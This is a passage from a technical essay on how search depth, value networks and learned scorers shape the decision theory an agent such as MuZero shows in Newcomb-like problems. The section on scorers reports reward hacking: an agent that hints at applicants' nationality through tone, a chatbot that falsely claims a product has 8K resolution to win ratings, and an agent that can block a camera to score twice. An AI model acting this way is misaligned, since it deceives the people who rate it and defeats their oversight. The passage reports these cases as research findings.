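In the earlier illustration with one planner and two models, swapping the model reversed the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem. That result depended on a policy network that gave both actions a probability of 0.5. Suppose instead that the network gives a probability of 0.99 to taking two boxes and 0.01 to taking one, as it might after long training against a predictor that knows only the policy. The developers then install a new model that predicts a payoff of 9 for one box and 6 for two. Dividing these by 15, the largest payoff in Bell and colleagues' version, gives values of 0.6 and 0.4, which need no further rescaling.

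The search begins with two boxes, which returns 0.4 every time. An untried action has a Q of zero, so one box has only the exploration term of the PUCT formula, which grows slowly:

| Simulations so far | PUCT score of one box, still untried | PUCT score of two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.089 | 0.572 |
| 800 | 0.365 | 0.445 |
| 1,128 | 0.439 | 0.438 |

With MuZero's usual 50 or 800 simulations, the search would never query the model about taking one box. After 1,128 simulations, the search tries one box, gets a value of 0.6, and uses every later simulation on it. But the agent chooses the action with the most visits, so the new model would not change its choice from two boxes to one until the search had run about 2,260 simulations.

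As a partial safeguard during training, MuZero mixes random noise into the policy network's probabilities at the root. The noise had a weight of a quarter in most of the tasks that Hamrick and colleagues studied. If it happened to be split evenly between the two actions, the probability of taking one box would rise from 0.01 to about 0.13, and the search would try it after 16 simulations. But the noise doesn't reach deeper nodes, and developers may switch it off when they test the agent.

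*Finding the Time to Think* (2026) describes how training the policy network to imitate the search concentrates the network's probabilities over many rounds, so that later searches are better targeted. The same process can make the search keep overlooking an action, because an action with few visits in one round starts the next with a lower probability.

### A leaf that hides a better continuation

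Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going right earns 3. Going left leads to a second choice, where the agent always takes an action that earns 2, although another action would earn 10. The value network learned from the agent's own games, so it values the state on the left at 2. If the search stops at that state, the agent goes right.

The 2 is a correct forecast of what this agent would earn on the left if it kept acting as it does now. MuZero's training produces such forecasts because the value targets come from the agent's own games. The search's value estimate, which forms part of the target in Atari, is an average of Q over the actions, weighted by how often the search visited each one. An action with one visit in 50 gets 2% of the weight, and an action with no visits gets none. Each of the value network's estimates therefore includes a forecast of the agent's own later actions.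 The planner compares later actions only within the search tree and takes those beyond it as given.

A deeper search can find the 10, but only if it tries the better action. Suppose the policy network gives that action a probability of 0.01, and gives left and right 0.5 each. If we divide the payoffs by ten and leave out MuZero's rescaling, the state on the left needs about 420 visits before the search tries the better action there. In a search of 800 simulations, that state gets only about 140 visits because right looks more valuable, so the low leaf value and the low probability together keep the search from finding the 10.

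This kind of forecast matters for decision theory when a predictor responds to the agent's habits. Suppose the agent can take a sure 7 or enter a room containing Bell and colleagues' two boxes, where the predictor knows only the agent's policy. An agent that always takes two boxes earns 5 in the room, so it takes the 7. An agent that always takes one box would earn 10. If developers rewrite the planner to take one box, entering the room becomes the better choice. But the value network still values the room at 5 until it has trained on new games, so an agent whose search doesn't extend into the room keeps taking the 7, and an observer could easily conclude that the rewrite had failed.

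### How well the model predicts unfamiliar behaviour

Looking further ahead would make the agent less dependent on leaf values, if the model is accurate about actions the agent doesn't normally take. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and Oliehoek, 2023) tests this accuracy. The researchers trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and a smaller number on the Atari game Breakout, saving copies of the agents throughout training. For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the discounted reward the model predicted with the reward the real game gave.

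When the actions came from the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero for short sequences and grew steadily with length. The longest sequences were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, the same lengths used to train the models. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their data.

The next test covered every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. Cart Pole has two actions, so this meant 256 sequences from each state. He and colleagues ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them, and found that the error increased as the likelihood fell. The pattern appeared in all three games and at every stage of training they examined. It seemed to become clearer with training, possibly because the agents' policies became more deterministic.

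They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the later, better policies. Deeper search won't find better behaviour if the model doesn't predict that such behaviour earns more reward.

Confounding like that in the forest example can't explain these errors, because all three games were deterministic and fully observable. The errors probably occurred because the models had too few examples of the rarer sequences, which more data could correct.

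To see how the errors affect planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the search depended on the model's own predictions. They then ran the search with the policy network's probabilities and with equal probabilities for all actions:

| Game | Learned model, equal probabilities | Learned model, policy network's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | worked to some degree, but much worse than the same search with a perfect model | beat the policy network alone, given enough simulations |
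| Lunar Lander | failed completely | beat the policy network alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | failed completely | improved with more simulations, but didn't beat the policy network alone |

Even where planning helped, it helped much less than it did with a perfect model. He and colleagues conclude that MuZero's model can't reliably evaluate unfamiliar policies, and that this limits how much planning can improve on the current policy. According to them, the policy network speeds up the search and also keeps it among actions for which the model is more accurate. Measurements in Cart Pole support this, since the model's errors on the imagined paths were smaller when the policy network guided the search.

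The Breakout result is the weakest evidence of the three because those agents were still early in learning. They trained for 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original MuZero work.

A policy network that keeps the search close to the agent's usual actions protects the agent from bad predictions about actions it rarely takes, but also preserves the agent's existing behavior.

### What search adds in training and in play

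Hamrick and colleagues measured how much of MuZero's performance comes from search. They used eight tasks: the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman, the small maze game Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated control tasks. They removed deep search from different parts of the agent and scored the results on a scale where 0 is an untrained agent and 100 is full MuZero.

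| Where the agent used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| nowhere, with one step of lookahead for training targets | 46.7 |
| only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| only to compute the policy network's training targets | 68.5 |
| for both purposes in training, but not at test time | 90.3 |
| everywhere | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from searching during training. At test time, the policy network could usually choose actions by itself with little loss. The scores below are medians over the training runs:

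| Task | Search on at test time | Search off at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | 620 | 203 |
| Cheetah (running) | 886 | 840 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 788 | 692 |
| Hero | 29,917 | 29,970 |
| Ms. Pacman | 45,347 | 41,960 |
| Minipacman | 310 | 300 |
| Sokoban, share of puzzles solved | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 9×9 Go, share of games won | 0.72 | 0.40 |

Hamrick and colleagues count only Acrobot and Go as tasks where search at test time helped a lot. Sokoban arguably counts too, because the share of unsolved puzzles rose from 3% to 15% without search.

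Trained agents gained little from more search. With 625 simulations per move, their median score across the seven tasks other than Go was 4.7 points lower than with the normal search budget. Scores rose slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban and fell on Minipacman. Even when the developers replaced the learned model with the game's own simulator, the median gain was only about 2 points.

The most revealing test used a breadth-first search, which ignores the policy network, tries all actions in turn and picks the one with the highest value. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the simulator instead of the learned model. Sokoban has five actions, so five steps of this search try each action once, and the resulting choices were much worse than the policy network's. The simulator makes no errors, so the fault must lie with the value network, which appears to be less accurate after actions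 the agent seldom takes. He et al. found the same weakness in the model after removing the value network. A planner that tries such actions therefore gets worse information from both the value network and the model.

Search at test time may change so little because the policy network has already learned the best actions, or because the model is too inaccurate for search to improve on the network's choices, as He and colleagues point out. In the first case, the planner still strongly influenced the agent, but earlier, when the policy network was learning to imitate the search. The network may then preserve choices that an earlier version of the planner made with an earlier version of the model.

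An agent's score is also an imperfect guide to its choices. Two agents can earn the same reward while choosing differently in many states, and a rare Newcomb-like decision would hardly affect an average score over thousands of ordinary decisions.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) repeats the warning that errors in MuZero's learned model can bias the search over long horizons. Guei and colleagues' 2025 version of *Demystifying MuZero Planning* partly revises this view by explaining why the agent can play well despite these errors.

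Researchers used a decoder to examine search trees in Gomoku, a board game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. Some branches included moves onto occupied points or continued after one side had won. The decoded boards became blurry there, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game.

The search compares averages over many imagined states, so errors in individual values matter less if they partly cancel. Guei and colleagues found that in Go, the model's values drifted both too high and too low, and averaging over 15 or 30 steps reduced the error substantially. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at about 0.2. In Pong, it stayed within a narrow range with or without averaging.

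Guei and colleagues then varied the number of simulations. More search improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell when the search used thousands of simulations. So planning with a learned model can still help, especially in board games, despite He and colleagues' finding. The two studies are compatible because He and colleagues' failures occurred without the policy network, which Guei and colleagues kept.

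Guei and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the search still converges on the best action if the average error goes to zero as the search grows. Random errors can average out this way, but a systematic error has the same sign on every visit, so averaging does not remove it. The confounded estimate of 1 for hugging the bear and a leaf value of 2 that reflects a habit are both systematic errors.

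Their measurements couldn't have detected the second kind of error, because they compared the value network's output for an imagined state with its output for the corresponding real state. If the network returns 2 in both cases, the measured error is zero, even if a better continuation is worth 10.

### A correct model with outdated networks

The most direct evidence that trained networks can override a planner comes from AlphaZero, whose search uses a correct model of the game. In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) trained policy and value networks on an 8×8 maze with two walls, each with a gap. They then moved the gaps and gave the search a correct model of the new maze, but kept the networks trained on the old one. They averaged each result over ten trained agents, with ten test runs per agent.

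When the gaps swapped sides, so that the old route was entirely wrong, the standard search performed poorly even with a relatively large number of simulations. Removing the policy network from the search helped in some of the milder changes, where only one gap had moved, but a modified search still performed far better.

The value network explains much of the remaining failure. It still assigned a high value to the place where the gap used to be. Walking into the wall there leaves the agent where it was, with no penalty, so each repeated attempt in the search lowers the estimate only through the discount factor of 0.95, and it takes 14 attempts to halve the value. Tamassia and Böhmer solved the problem by combining three changes: the search ignored the policy network and always followed the highest value, it kept its tree from one move to the next, and it did not return to states already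 on the same path. Without the last change, performance was close to zero at every budget they tested. Even with a tree of 512 nodes, the search stayed in front of the old gap and never got beyond the obstacle.

These mazes are small and deterministic and contain no predictor, so they show only that the effect can occur. But they separate the possible causes well, because the agent kept to a plan that suited its training maze even though the model was correct and the search maximised as designed. An agent that had learned to take two boxes could similarly persist after its developers corrected its model of the predictor.

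### Comparing choices with search on, off and deepened

Where search changes few choices, the decision theory that an agent shows in its behaviour is largely the one that earlier training stored in its networks. Developers can find out how far this applies to a particular agent by presenting the same decisions several times. They should record what the policy network chooses alone, what the agent chooses with its normal search, and what it chooses with a search ten or a hundred times larger. They should also log how many visits each action at the root received. For an agent whose policy network favours two boxes, the results might look like this:

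| Normal search | Deepened search | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | the search and the model override the policy network |
| two boxes | one box | the model favours one box, but the policy network outweighs it at the normal budget |
| two boxes | two boxes, with many visits to one box | the model and the value network also favour two boxes |
| two boxes | two boxes, with hardly any visits to one box | the search has not really compared the actions |
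| one box | two boxes | deeper search has exposed either a better estimate or a growing error |

If all the choices agree, the developers can learn more by replacing the model with one that ranks the two actions in the opposite order, while leaving the policy and value networks unchanged. If the choice stays the same, the networks are deciding it. If it reverses, the model does influence the choice, and the choices originally agreed because the policy network had already learned what the model implied.

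Giving all the root actions equal probabilities is a quick way to make the search compare them. It's better to change only the root. Results from He and colleagues and Hamrick and colleagues suggest that removing the policy network's guidance throughout the tree will often break the agent, and a developer would learn little about its decision theory from the bad choices that followed.

To test a leaf value, developers can start the agent from the corresponding real state and make it follow the behaviour they want to evaluate. In the example with left and right, taking the neglected action once would earn 10 and show that the estimate of 2 depended on a habit. In the room with the two boxes, the predictor responds to the policy, so the agent would have to follow the new policy for more than one trial, until the forecast changed.

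A deeper search can amplify the model's errors, so it doesn't necessarily give a more accurate answer. If the agent's choice changes with search depth, developers should compare the reward it predicts with the reward it receives before deciding which search to trust.

Switching the search off has a limitation too, because a network may plan without any search code. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies such an agent on box-pushing puzzles. In some puzzles, a tempting first push would block a corridor the agent needed later. When given extra steps of computation before its first move, the agent extended its internal plan back along the corridor and took the blockage into account. If a network has learned to do this, its choices with the search off may still come from comparing options, through a procedure that isn't in the planner's code.

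## When the learned scorer follows a decision theory of its own

In the examples so far, the reward has been a fact about the world, such as points in a game or money in a box. Developers who can't measure what they want directly often train a separate network to score what the agent does, using ratings from people or from another AI system. If the scorer has to estimate how much good an action did, it must make some assumption about what the action is evidence for, and the planner may make a different one.

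Oesterheld studied approval-directed agents, which choose their actions to maximise the score they get from an overseer. The overseer can be a person or a program, and both it and the agent may use either EDT or CDT. The agent's theory determines its choice if the overseer bases the score on the observed outcome, but the overseer's theory does if it bases the score only on the action.

### The causal diagram and the two scoring formulas

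The diagram has five main variables:

- A is the agent's action.
- H is the history of the world. One part of it, Hₚ, influences the action, and another part, H_f, is what the action influences.
- O is what the overseer observes of H.
- Eᵣ is information about how to score that only the overseer has, such as values the developers couldn't express in a form the agent can use.
- R is the score.

Arrows run from Hₚ to A, from A to H_f, from H to O, and from A, O and Eᵣ to R. In Newcomb's problem, Hₚ covers the agent's predisposition and the forecast and box contents that follow from it. The overseer also knows everything the agent knows, and wants the score to estimate U(H), the utility of the history. An EDT overseer computes

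r = E[U(H) | eᵣ, a, o]

and a CDT overseer computes

r = E[U(H) | eᵣ, do(a), o]

where lower-case letters are the values the variables take. The agent then maximises E[R | a] if it follows EDT, or E[R | do(a)] if it follows CDT.

Once the agent has taken both boxes, even a causal decision theorist expects that it probably got only $1,000, so the first formula gives the better estimate of what happened. But the agent will choose its action by whichever formula produces the score. An overseer who believes in CDT and wants the agent to take both boxes may therefore have to use the second formula and give scores that she knows are poor estimates.

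### Scores that rest on the outcome

Suppose the overseer's observation is so informative that the action adds nothing to it:

E[U | eᵣ, a, o] = E[U | eᵣ, o]

E[U | eᵣ, do(a), o] = E[U | eᵣ, o]

The right-hand sides are the same, so the two scoring formulas always give the same number. For an EDT agent with a CDT overseer, the sums run over the possible values of Eᵣ and O:

E[R | a] = Σ P(eᵣ, o | a) × E[U | eᵣ, do(a), o]

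= Σ P(eᵣ, o | a) × E[U | eᵣ, a, o]

= E[U | a]

The first line averages the score over everything the overseer might see. The second swaps one scoring formula for the other. The third uses the law of total expectation, by which the average of the possible later estimates equals the current estimate. With an EDT overseer, the calculation starts at the second line.

For a CDT agent with an EDT overseer, the weights change and the steps stay the same:

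E[R | do(a)] = Σ P(eᵣ, o | do(a)) × E[U | eᵣ, a, o]

= Σ P(eᵣ, o | do(a)) × E[U | eᵣ, do(a), o]

= E[U | do(a)]

The law still applies because the probabilities given do(a) form an ordinary distribution. So each agent maximises utility according to its own decision theory, whichever formula the overseer uses.

### Scores that rest on the action alone

Now suppose the overseer learns nothing about the outcome except what the action implies. O then drops out of both scoring formulas. An EDT agent with an EDT overseer maximises E[U | a], again by the law of total expectation. With a CDT overseer, the same agent gets

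E[R | a] = Σ P(eᵣ | a) × E[U | eᵣ, do(a)]

= Σ P(eᵣ | do(a)) × E[U | eᵣ, do(a)]

= E[U | do(a)]

The middle step works because the overseer's private information is independent of the action, so its probabilities are the same whether the agent observes the action or sets it.

A CDT agent makes the same choice as an EDT agent with the same overseer, so it needs no separate calculation. With O removed, the action affects the score only through the direct arrow, and no confounder influences both, so E[R | do(a)] = E[R | a].

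### Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent made. In the other, the money is invested out of the overseer's sight, so the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. The table gives all eight combinations. The causal calculations assume a 50% chance that the opaque box is full.

| The score rests on | Agent | Overseer | Combined behaviour | Expected score, one box | Expected score, two boxes |
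|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the money | CDT | EDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| the money | CDT | CDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| the money | EDT | EDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| the money | EDT | CDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| the action | CDT | EDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| the action | CDT | CDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| the action | EDT | EDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| the action | EDT | CDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 |

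The fifth row is perhaps the most surprising, because a CDT agent takes one box. It is still following CDT, because although it can't affect what is in the box, taking one box causes the overseer to give a score of 900,000 instead of 101,000.

According to Oesterheld, Paul Christiano had already noted in 2014, without a proof, that when an overseer scores an agent's actions, the overseer's decision theory determines how the agent chooses. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* presents this as an advantage, because developers don't have to commit the agent to one formulation of decision theory when they build it. That seems right if a thoughtful person gives the scores, but training may leave a learned scorer with a decision theory that nobody chose.

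### Scores that rest on both

Most overseers will see some of the outcome and infer the rest. Whose decision theory determines the agent's choice then depends on whether the overseer sees the part that the action is evidence about. In the earlier example of the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats, suppose the overseer can see that the agent enjoyed stroking the kitten but can't see whether it is infected. An EDT overseer will score refraining higher, and a CDT overseer will score stroking higher. EDT and CDT agents will both follow these scores, so the overseer's theory determines the choice even though the overseer observed everything the action caused.

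The stakes matter too. Suppose the overseer of Newcomb's problem sees the money with probability q, and otherwise scores the action alone. A CDT agent with an EDT overseer takes one box if

(1 − q) × $799,000 > q × $1,000

which holds for any q below 99.875%. An EDT agent with a CDT overseer takes one box for any q above 0.125%. So if the two disagree, the agent takes one box over almost the whole range, because the evidential calculation sees a difference of $799,000 between the actions and the causal one sees only $1,000. With Bell and colleagues' smaller payoffs and the same predictor, the two thresholds are 37.5% and 62.5%, and neither theory dominates. Oesterheld's advice for mixed cases is to make sure that the agent and the overseer follow the same theory.

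### From overseers to learned scorers

Oesterheld's paper doesn't discuss planners with learned scorers, so applying its result to them is an inference. The planner and world model take the place of the agent, and the scorer takes the place of the overseer.

A value network trained on received rewards resembles an overseer who sees the money. It estimates value before the outcome is known, but it was trained to match what actually happened, so nobody had to judge what the action was evidence for. The agent's decision theory should therefore prevail. In MuZero, finding that theory means examining the planner and the world model, and the answer depends on the training data and on what the predictor can foresee.

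A reward model that rates a proposed action by its expected merit resembles an overseer who sees only the action. If its raters thought that taking one box was the better choice in Newcomb's problem, it will score that action higher, and a planner that maximises the score will take one box. Changing the world model's predictions about the box will not change this choice unless the reward model receives those predictions as input.

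Some scorers rate imagined outcomes, as V-JEPA 2-AC does when it compares predicted features with a goal image. Such a scorer can learn from human ratings and still leave the decision theory to the world model, which determines the outcomes it rates. However, if the imagined outcome leaves out the box's contents and the scorer also receives the action, the scorer has to infer the contents from the action, and its own decision theory matters again.

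Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, built a scorer that doesn't fit fully into either group. The agent should push a box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. Two classifiers receive the time, the state and the action. One predicts whether the agent will behave as intended, the other predicts whether it will cheat, and the score is the difference between their predictions. The scorer is given only the action and its setting, but it was trained on recorded episodes. Its predictions are therefore conditional on how the agents in those episodes behaved, and may be confounded as a result. They don't depend on any rater's views about decision theory.

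In Heath's best run with a learned scorer, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. The run was a pilot of 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million. The low rate is probably due to too little training, and it is not evidence of which decision theory the scorer had learned.

### Reasons to score actions or outcomes

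Developers usually choose between scoring actions and scoring outcomes for reasons unrelated to decision theory. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring actions to prevent reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. The method trains an agent to maximise only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The estimate must not depend on observing what the action led to.

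One of their experiments shows why. A language model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct answer every time. When the first step was scored by judging the rewritten text itself, the agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality. But when it was scored by passing the text to a frozen decision-maker and checking the decision, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the text's tone.

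Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to form such a score, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The last column of the table applies Oesterheld's result to them, which the MONA paper doesn't do.

| How the overseer forms the score | What the score rests on | Whose decision theory should prevail |
|---|---|---|
| predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | the action | the overseer's |
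| predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | the action | the overseer's |
| asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | the action | the predictor's |
| finishes the task in a simulator | a simulated outcome | the one implicit in the simulator |
| has the agent finish the task in a simulator | a simulated outcome | the one implicit in the simulator |
| lets the agent finish the real task and adds up the rewards | the real outcome | the agent's |

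So the constructions that best prevent multi-step reward hacking also give the scorer the most influence over the agent's decision theory. The way the score is formed can even determine that theory by accident. For example, if a prediction market cancels all bets on an action unless the agent takes it, its prices should approximate E[U | a], and an agent that maximises them will behave like an EDT agent.

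*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues for the opposite choice. Raters normally judge a chatbot's advice before they know how it turned out, so the chatbot can earn a high rating by making them too optimistic. In a simulated shop, training on immediate ratings increased satisfaction while the customers' actual utility fell below zero. One chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. When the raters saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, utility rose during training and ended above zero. The raters and customers in these training runs were language models.

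Farquhar and colleagues reply that outcome-based feedback can reward multi-step hacks. They argue that it would be safer to keep judging actions in advance and to handle flattery and similar single-step problems in other ways. The two experiments cover different failures, so neither shows which approach is better overall.

The simulator in *RLHS* can draw the state of the world without taking the chatbot's answer as input, which prevents the answer from distorting the simulation. This design also affects which decision theory the agent learns to follow, though Liang and colleagues don't discuss that. In Newcomb's problem, such a simulator would draw the opaque box's contents independently of the action. The box would be equally likely to be full for either action, so the agent would learn to take both boxes. If the simulator instead took the action as input and were trained on data from a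 predictor that was right 90% of the time, it would draw a full box after 90% of one-box choices, and the agent would learn to take only the opaque box.

### Where the analogy weakens

The proofs cover single decisions. A whole policy can count as one decision, but a planner that adds up several steps may combine both kinds of score. Farquhar and colleagues describe a variant of their method that sums the actual rewards for a number of steps, then adds the overseer's estimate of everything after them. The agent's decision theory would apply to the early rewards and the overseer's theory to the final estimate, so summing rewards over more steps could change the agent's choice in a Newcomb-like problem even if neither theory changed.

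Oesterheld also assumes that the agent has already formed its model of the world and follows a known theory, and leaves open which theory, if any, describes existing learning algorithms. Bell and colleagues' theorem, which Oesterheld co-authored, seems to be the closest later work on that question, but it doesn't extend the result about overseers. For a learner, the upper half of the table of eight combinations has no fixed entry under "agent", because the learner's eventual choice depends on what the predictor can foresee.

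The assumption that the overseer has all the information the agent has often fails for learned scorers, which may receive only a short description of the action. Suppose the agent has looked inside the opaque box and seen that it is empty, but an EDT scorer receives only the action. The scorer still awards 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking two, so the agent takes only the empty box and gets nothing. An EDT agent acting on its own information would take both.

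The proofs also require the score to be an expectation of utility. The inflated ratings in the simulated shop were not, and an overseer could also reward certain actions as right in themselves. An observer who saw such an agent take one box might then mistake a bias or a rule for a decision theory. The result also does not carry over easily to planners that do not maximise an expectation, such as those that guard against the worst case, because the law of total expectation no longer applies.

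Another gap is that the diagram excludes copies of the agent. Two copies' choices remain correlated even if one knows their shared source code, and a standard causal graph can't represent that. If one adds a node for the shared program's output and treats it as a cause of both choices, the proofs carry over unchanged. Oesterheld expects similar results under other approaches but doesn't prove them.

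### Checking what the scorer learned from

Developers should first check whether the scorer's training targets were outcomes or judgements of actions, by looking at what was recorded for each example and whether the raters knew the outcome when they gave their ratings. A name such as "reward model" or "value network" doesn't show which they were, as Heath's classifiers demonstrate.

If the scorer was trained on outcomes, the next step is to check the training data for confounders and predictors, as for a world model. If it was trained on judgements, the developers need to find out how the judge reasons about Newcomb-like problems. When the judge is a language model, a suitable benchmark is DTBench, which Redwood Research created and Epoch AI describes. It has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 that test attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box.

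A model's attitudes may not match the simplest form of either EDT or CDT. The forum post *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* describes an informal test of models from early 2026. The models took one box in Newcomb's problem but chose to smoke in the case where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. An agent following simple EDT would not smoke, and one following CDT would take both boxes. The models' answers could fit EDT with the tickle defence, or the models may just be repeating popular answers. The post also cites a 2024 paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, in which more capable models were more likely to take one box. Replacing a scorer with a newer model could therefore change the agent's choices even if the planner and world model stay the same.

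Answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from the scores a model gives, so it is better to test the scores directly. Developers can describe Newcomb's problem to the scorer, ask it to score each action in dollars, and vary the stated accuracy α of the predictor. For an EDT scorer, the advantage of one box over two should be

(2α − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

which rises from −$1,000 at 50% accuracy to $799,000 at 90%. For a CDT scorer with a fixed belief about the box, it should stay at −$1,000 throughout. Because language models have read a great deal about Newcomb's problem, the test should also include the same structure in an unfamiliar setting, for example a supplier who ships extra stock only to shops that it expects to decline a small rebate.

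## How developers can make the planner set the decision theory

With MuZero's search, swapping the model reversed the choice in Newcomb's problem. Changing the planner's queries can also change the choice, even if the model stays the same. This requires a model with more structure than MuZero's, which accepts only one kind of query.

### One model and several queries

MacDermott and colleagues describe a suitable kind of model, the mechanised causal graph. An ordinary causal graph for Newcomb's problem has nodes for the action, the prediction and the utility. A mechanised graph adds a mechanism node for each, which sets how that quantity depends on its causes. The action's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. An arrow runs from the decision rule to the prediction's mechanism, because the forecast depends on the kind of agent the predictor faces. The rule therefore influences the utility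 through both the action and the prediction.

Suppose the model gives equal chances to the rules "take one box" and "take both", the action follows the rule, and the predictor forecasts the rule correctly 90% of the time. With a for the action and r for the rule, a planner can send this model three queries:

- E[U | a] treats the action as evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction. One box is worth $900,000 and two are worth $101,000.
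- E[U | do(a)] cuts the arrow from the rule to the action, so the chance of a full box stays at 50%. One box is worth $500,000 and two are worth $501,000.
- E[U | do(r)] sets the rule itself and leaves both paths open. One box is worth $900,000 and two are worth $101,000.

The third query comes from functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed. Under FDT, an agent chooses how it would like every instance of its decision procedure to behave. MacDermott and colleagues define FDT as CDT, except that the agent chooses a rule without conditioning on what it has observed and uses a logical notion of causation, in which changing a program's output changes that output everywhere the program runs.

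With x for the agent's observations, the main theories in their classification compare as follows:

| Theory | Query | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U \| a, x] | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | E[U \| do(a), x] | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Policy-level EDT | E[U \| r] | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Policy-level CDT | E[U \| do(r)], physical arrows | one box | one box | defect |
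| FDT | E[U \| do(r)], logical arrows | one box | one box | cooperate |

The second column also shows what the model must include for each theory. EDT needs only probabilities and CDT also needs causal arrows, but neither needs a node for the rule. Policy-level EDT needs probabilities that cover the rule, and policy-level CDT needs the effects of setting the rule. One could in principle estimate those effects by assigning rules to agents at random.

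To use FDT, an agent must know the effects of a logical intervention. According to MacDermott and colleagues, nobody can yet explain how an agent could discover those effects by observation or experiment, even in principle. They think policy-level EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because the two theories seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined. A developer who wants copies of an agent to cooperate therefore has a method for training a policy-level EDT model, but none for training an FDT model.

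### Drawing the hidden state before the action

A planner can also hold the current state fixed without any causal notation. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced POMCP, a planner for tasks in which the agent sees only part of the current state. The agent represents its belief as a collection of possible states. Each simulation draws one of these states before the tree search chooses an action and runs a simulator from that state.

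If the contents of the opaque box belong to the state, the simulation fixes them before it considers an action. The planner then estimates

Σₛ P(s) × E[U | s, a]

which is the causal formula. If half the states in the collection have a full box, one box is worth $500,000 and two are worth $501,000, so the planner takes both.

The planner may need a very long search to find that taking two boxes pays $1,000 more on average. Payoffs for the same action differ by $1,000,000 depending on the draw, so after 1,000 simulations of each action, each average is still uncertain by about $16,000. Reducing the uncertainty in the difference between the averages to $1,000 would take about 500,000 simulations per action. With far fewer, the planner's choice is close to random, and an observer could mistake a run of one-box choices for EDT. Testing both actions on the same draws removes the problem, because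 two boxes then pay exactly $1,000 more every time.

The design keeps a fact independent of the agent's action only if the developers put that fact in the state. Suppose the simulator instead draws the box's contents when the agent opens it, and makes them match the action 90% of the time. The search code is unchanged, but taking one box now has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has an expected value of $101,000. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty to put in the hidden state and which to treat as chance.

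This kind of planner also ignores what its past actions reveal about the state. After each real action, POMCP simulates that action from sampled states and keeps the results that match the new observation. The calculation leaves out how likely the agent was to take that action in each state. In the example of the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats, a POMCP agent that had just stroked a kitten would still give itself a 50% chance of infection until it noticed a symptom. Everitt and colleagues' causal agent would raise the figure to 80%, because it treats past actions as evidence and excludes only the action under consideration. The two agents would make the same first choice but could differ on the next, such as whether to pay for a parasite test.

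### Applying the do-operator to a learned model

Cannizzaro and Kunze (2023), in *CAR-DESPOT*, modified AR-DESPOT, an existing planner for partly observed tasks, to make a causal query to a learned model. They tested the new planner in simulation on a robot crossing a small grid. The robot earns 100 for reaching a goal three cells above its start, loses 50 for a collision and loses 1 for each move. The short route along the left edge passes an electromagnet, which disturbs the robot's sense of direction in one cell.

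In that cell, the robot's heading is correct 80% of the time, off by 90 degrees to the left 10% of the time, and off by 90 degrees to the right 10% of the time. The robot can't detect the error, but it has a built-in reflex that selects "up" 5% of the time when the heading is correct and 85% of the time when it is wrong. The heading error is a confounder because it influences both the recorded action and where the robot ends up.

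Among the recorded "up" moves in that cell, the heading was wrong in

(0.2 × 0.85) / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 81%

of cases. Cannizzaro and Kunze's conditional estimate of the chance that "up" moves the robot up is therefore only 0.1914. Their interventional estimate is 0.7229. Both estimates come from sampling, and exact arithmetic on the stated probabilities gives about 0.21 and 0.73.

They fitted one model to 800,000 simulated records and used it with two planners that differed only in the query. Each planner ran 100 times:

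| | Conditional query | Interventional query |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, learned model | 0.74 ± 7.73 | 21.93 ± 9.21 |
| Mean reward, true model | 10.81 ± 8.53 | 15.54 ± 9.34 |
| Runs that reached the goal, learned model | 42 | 53 |

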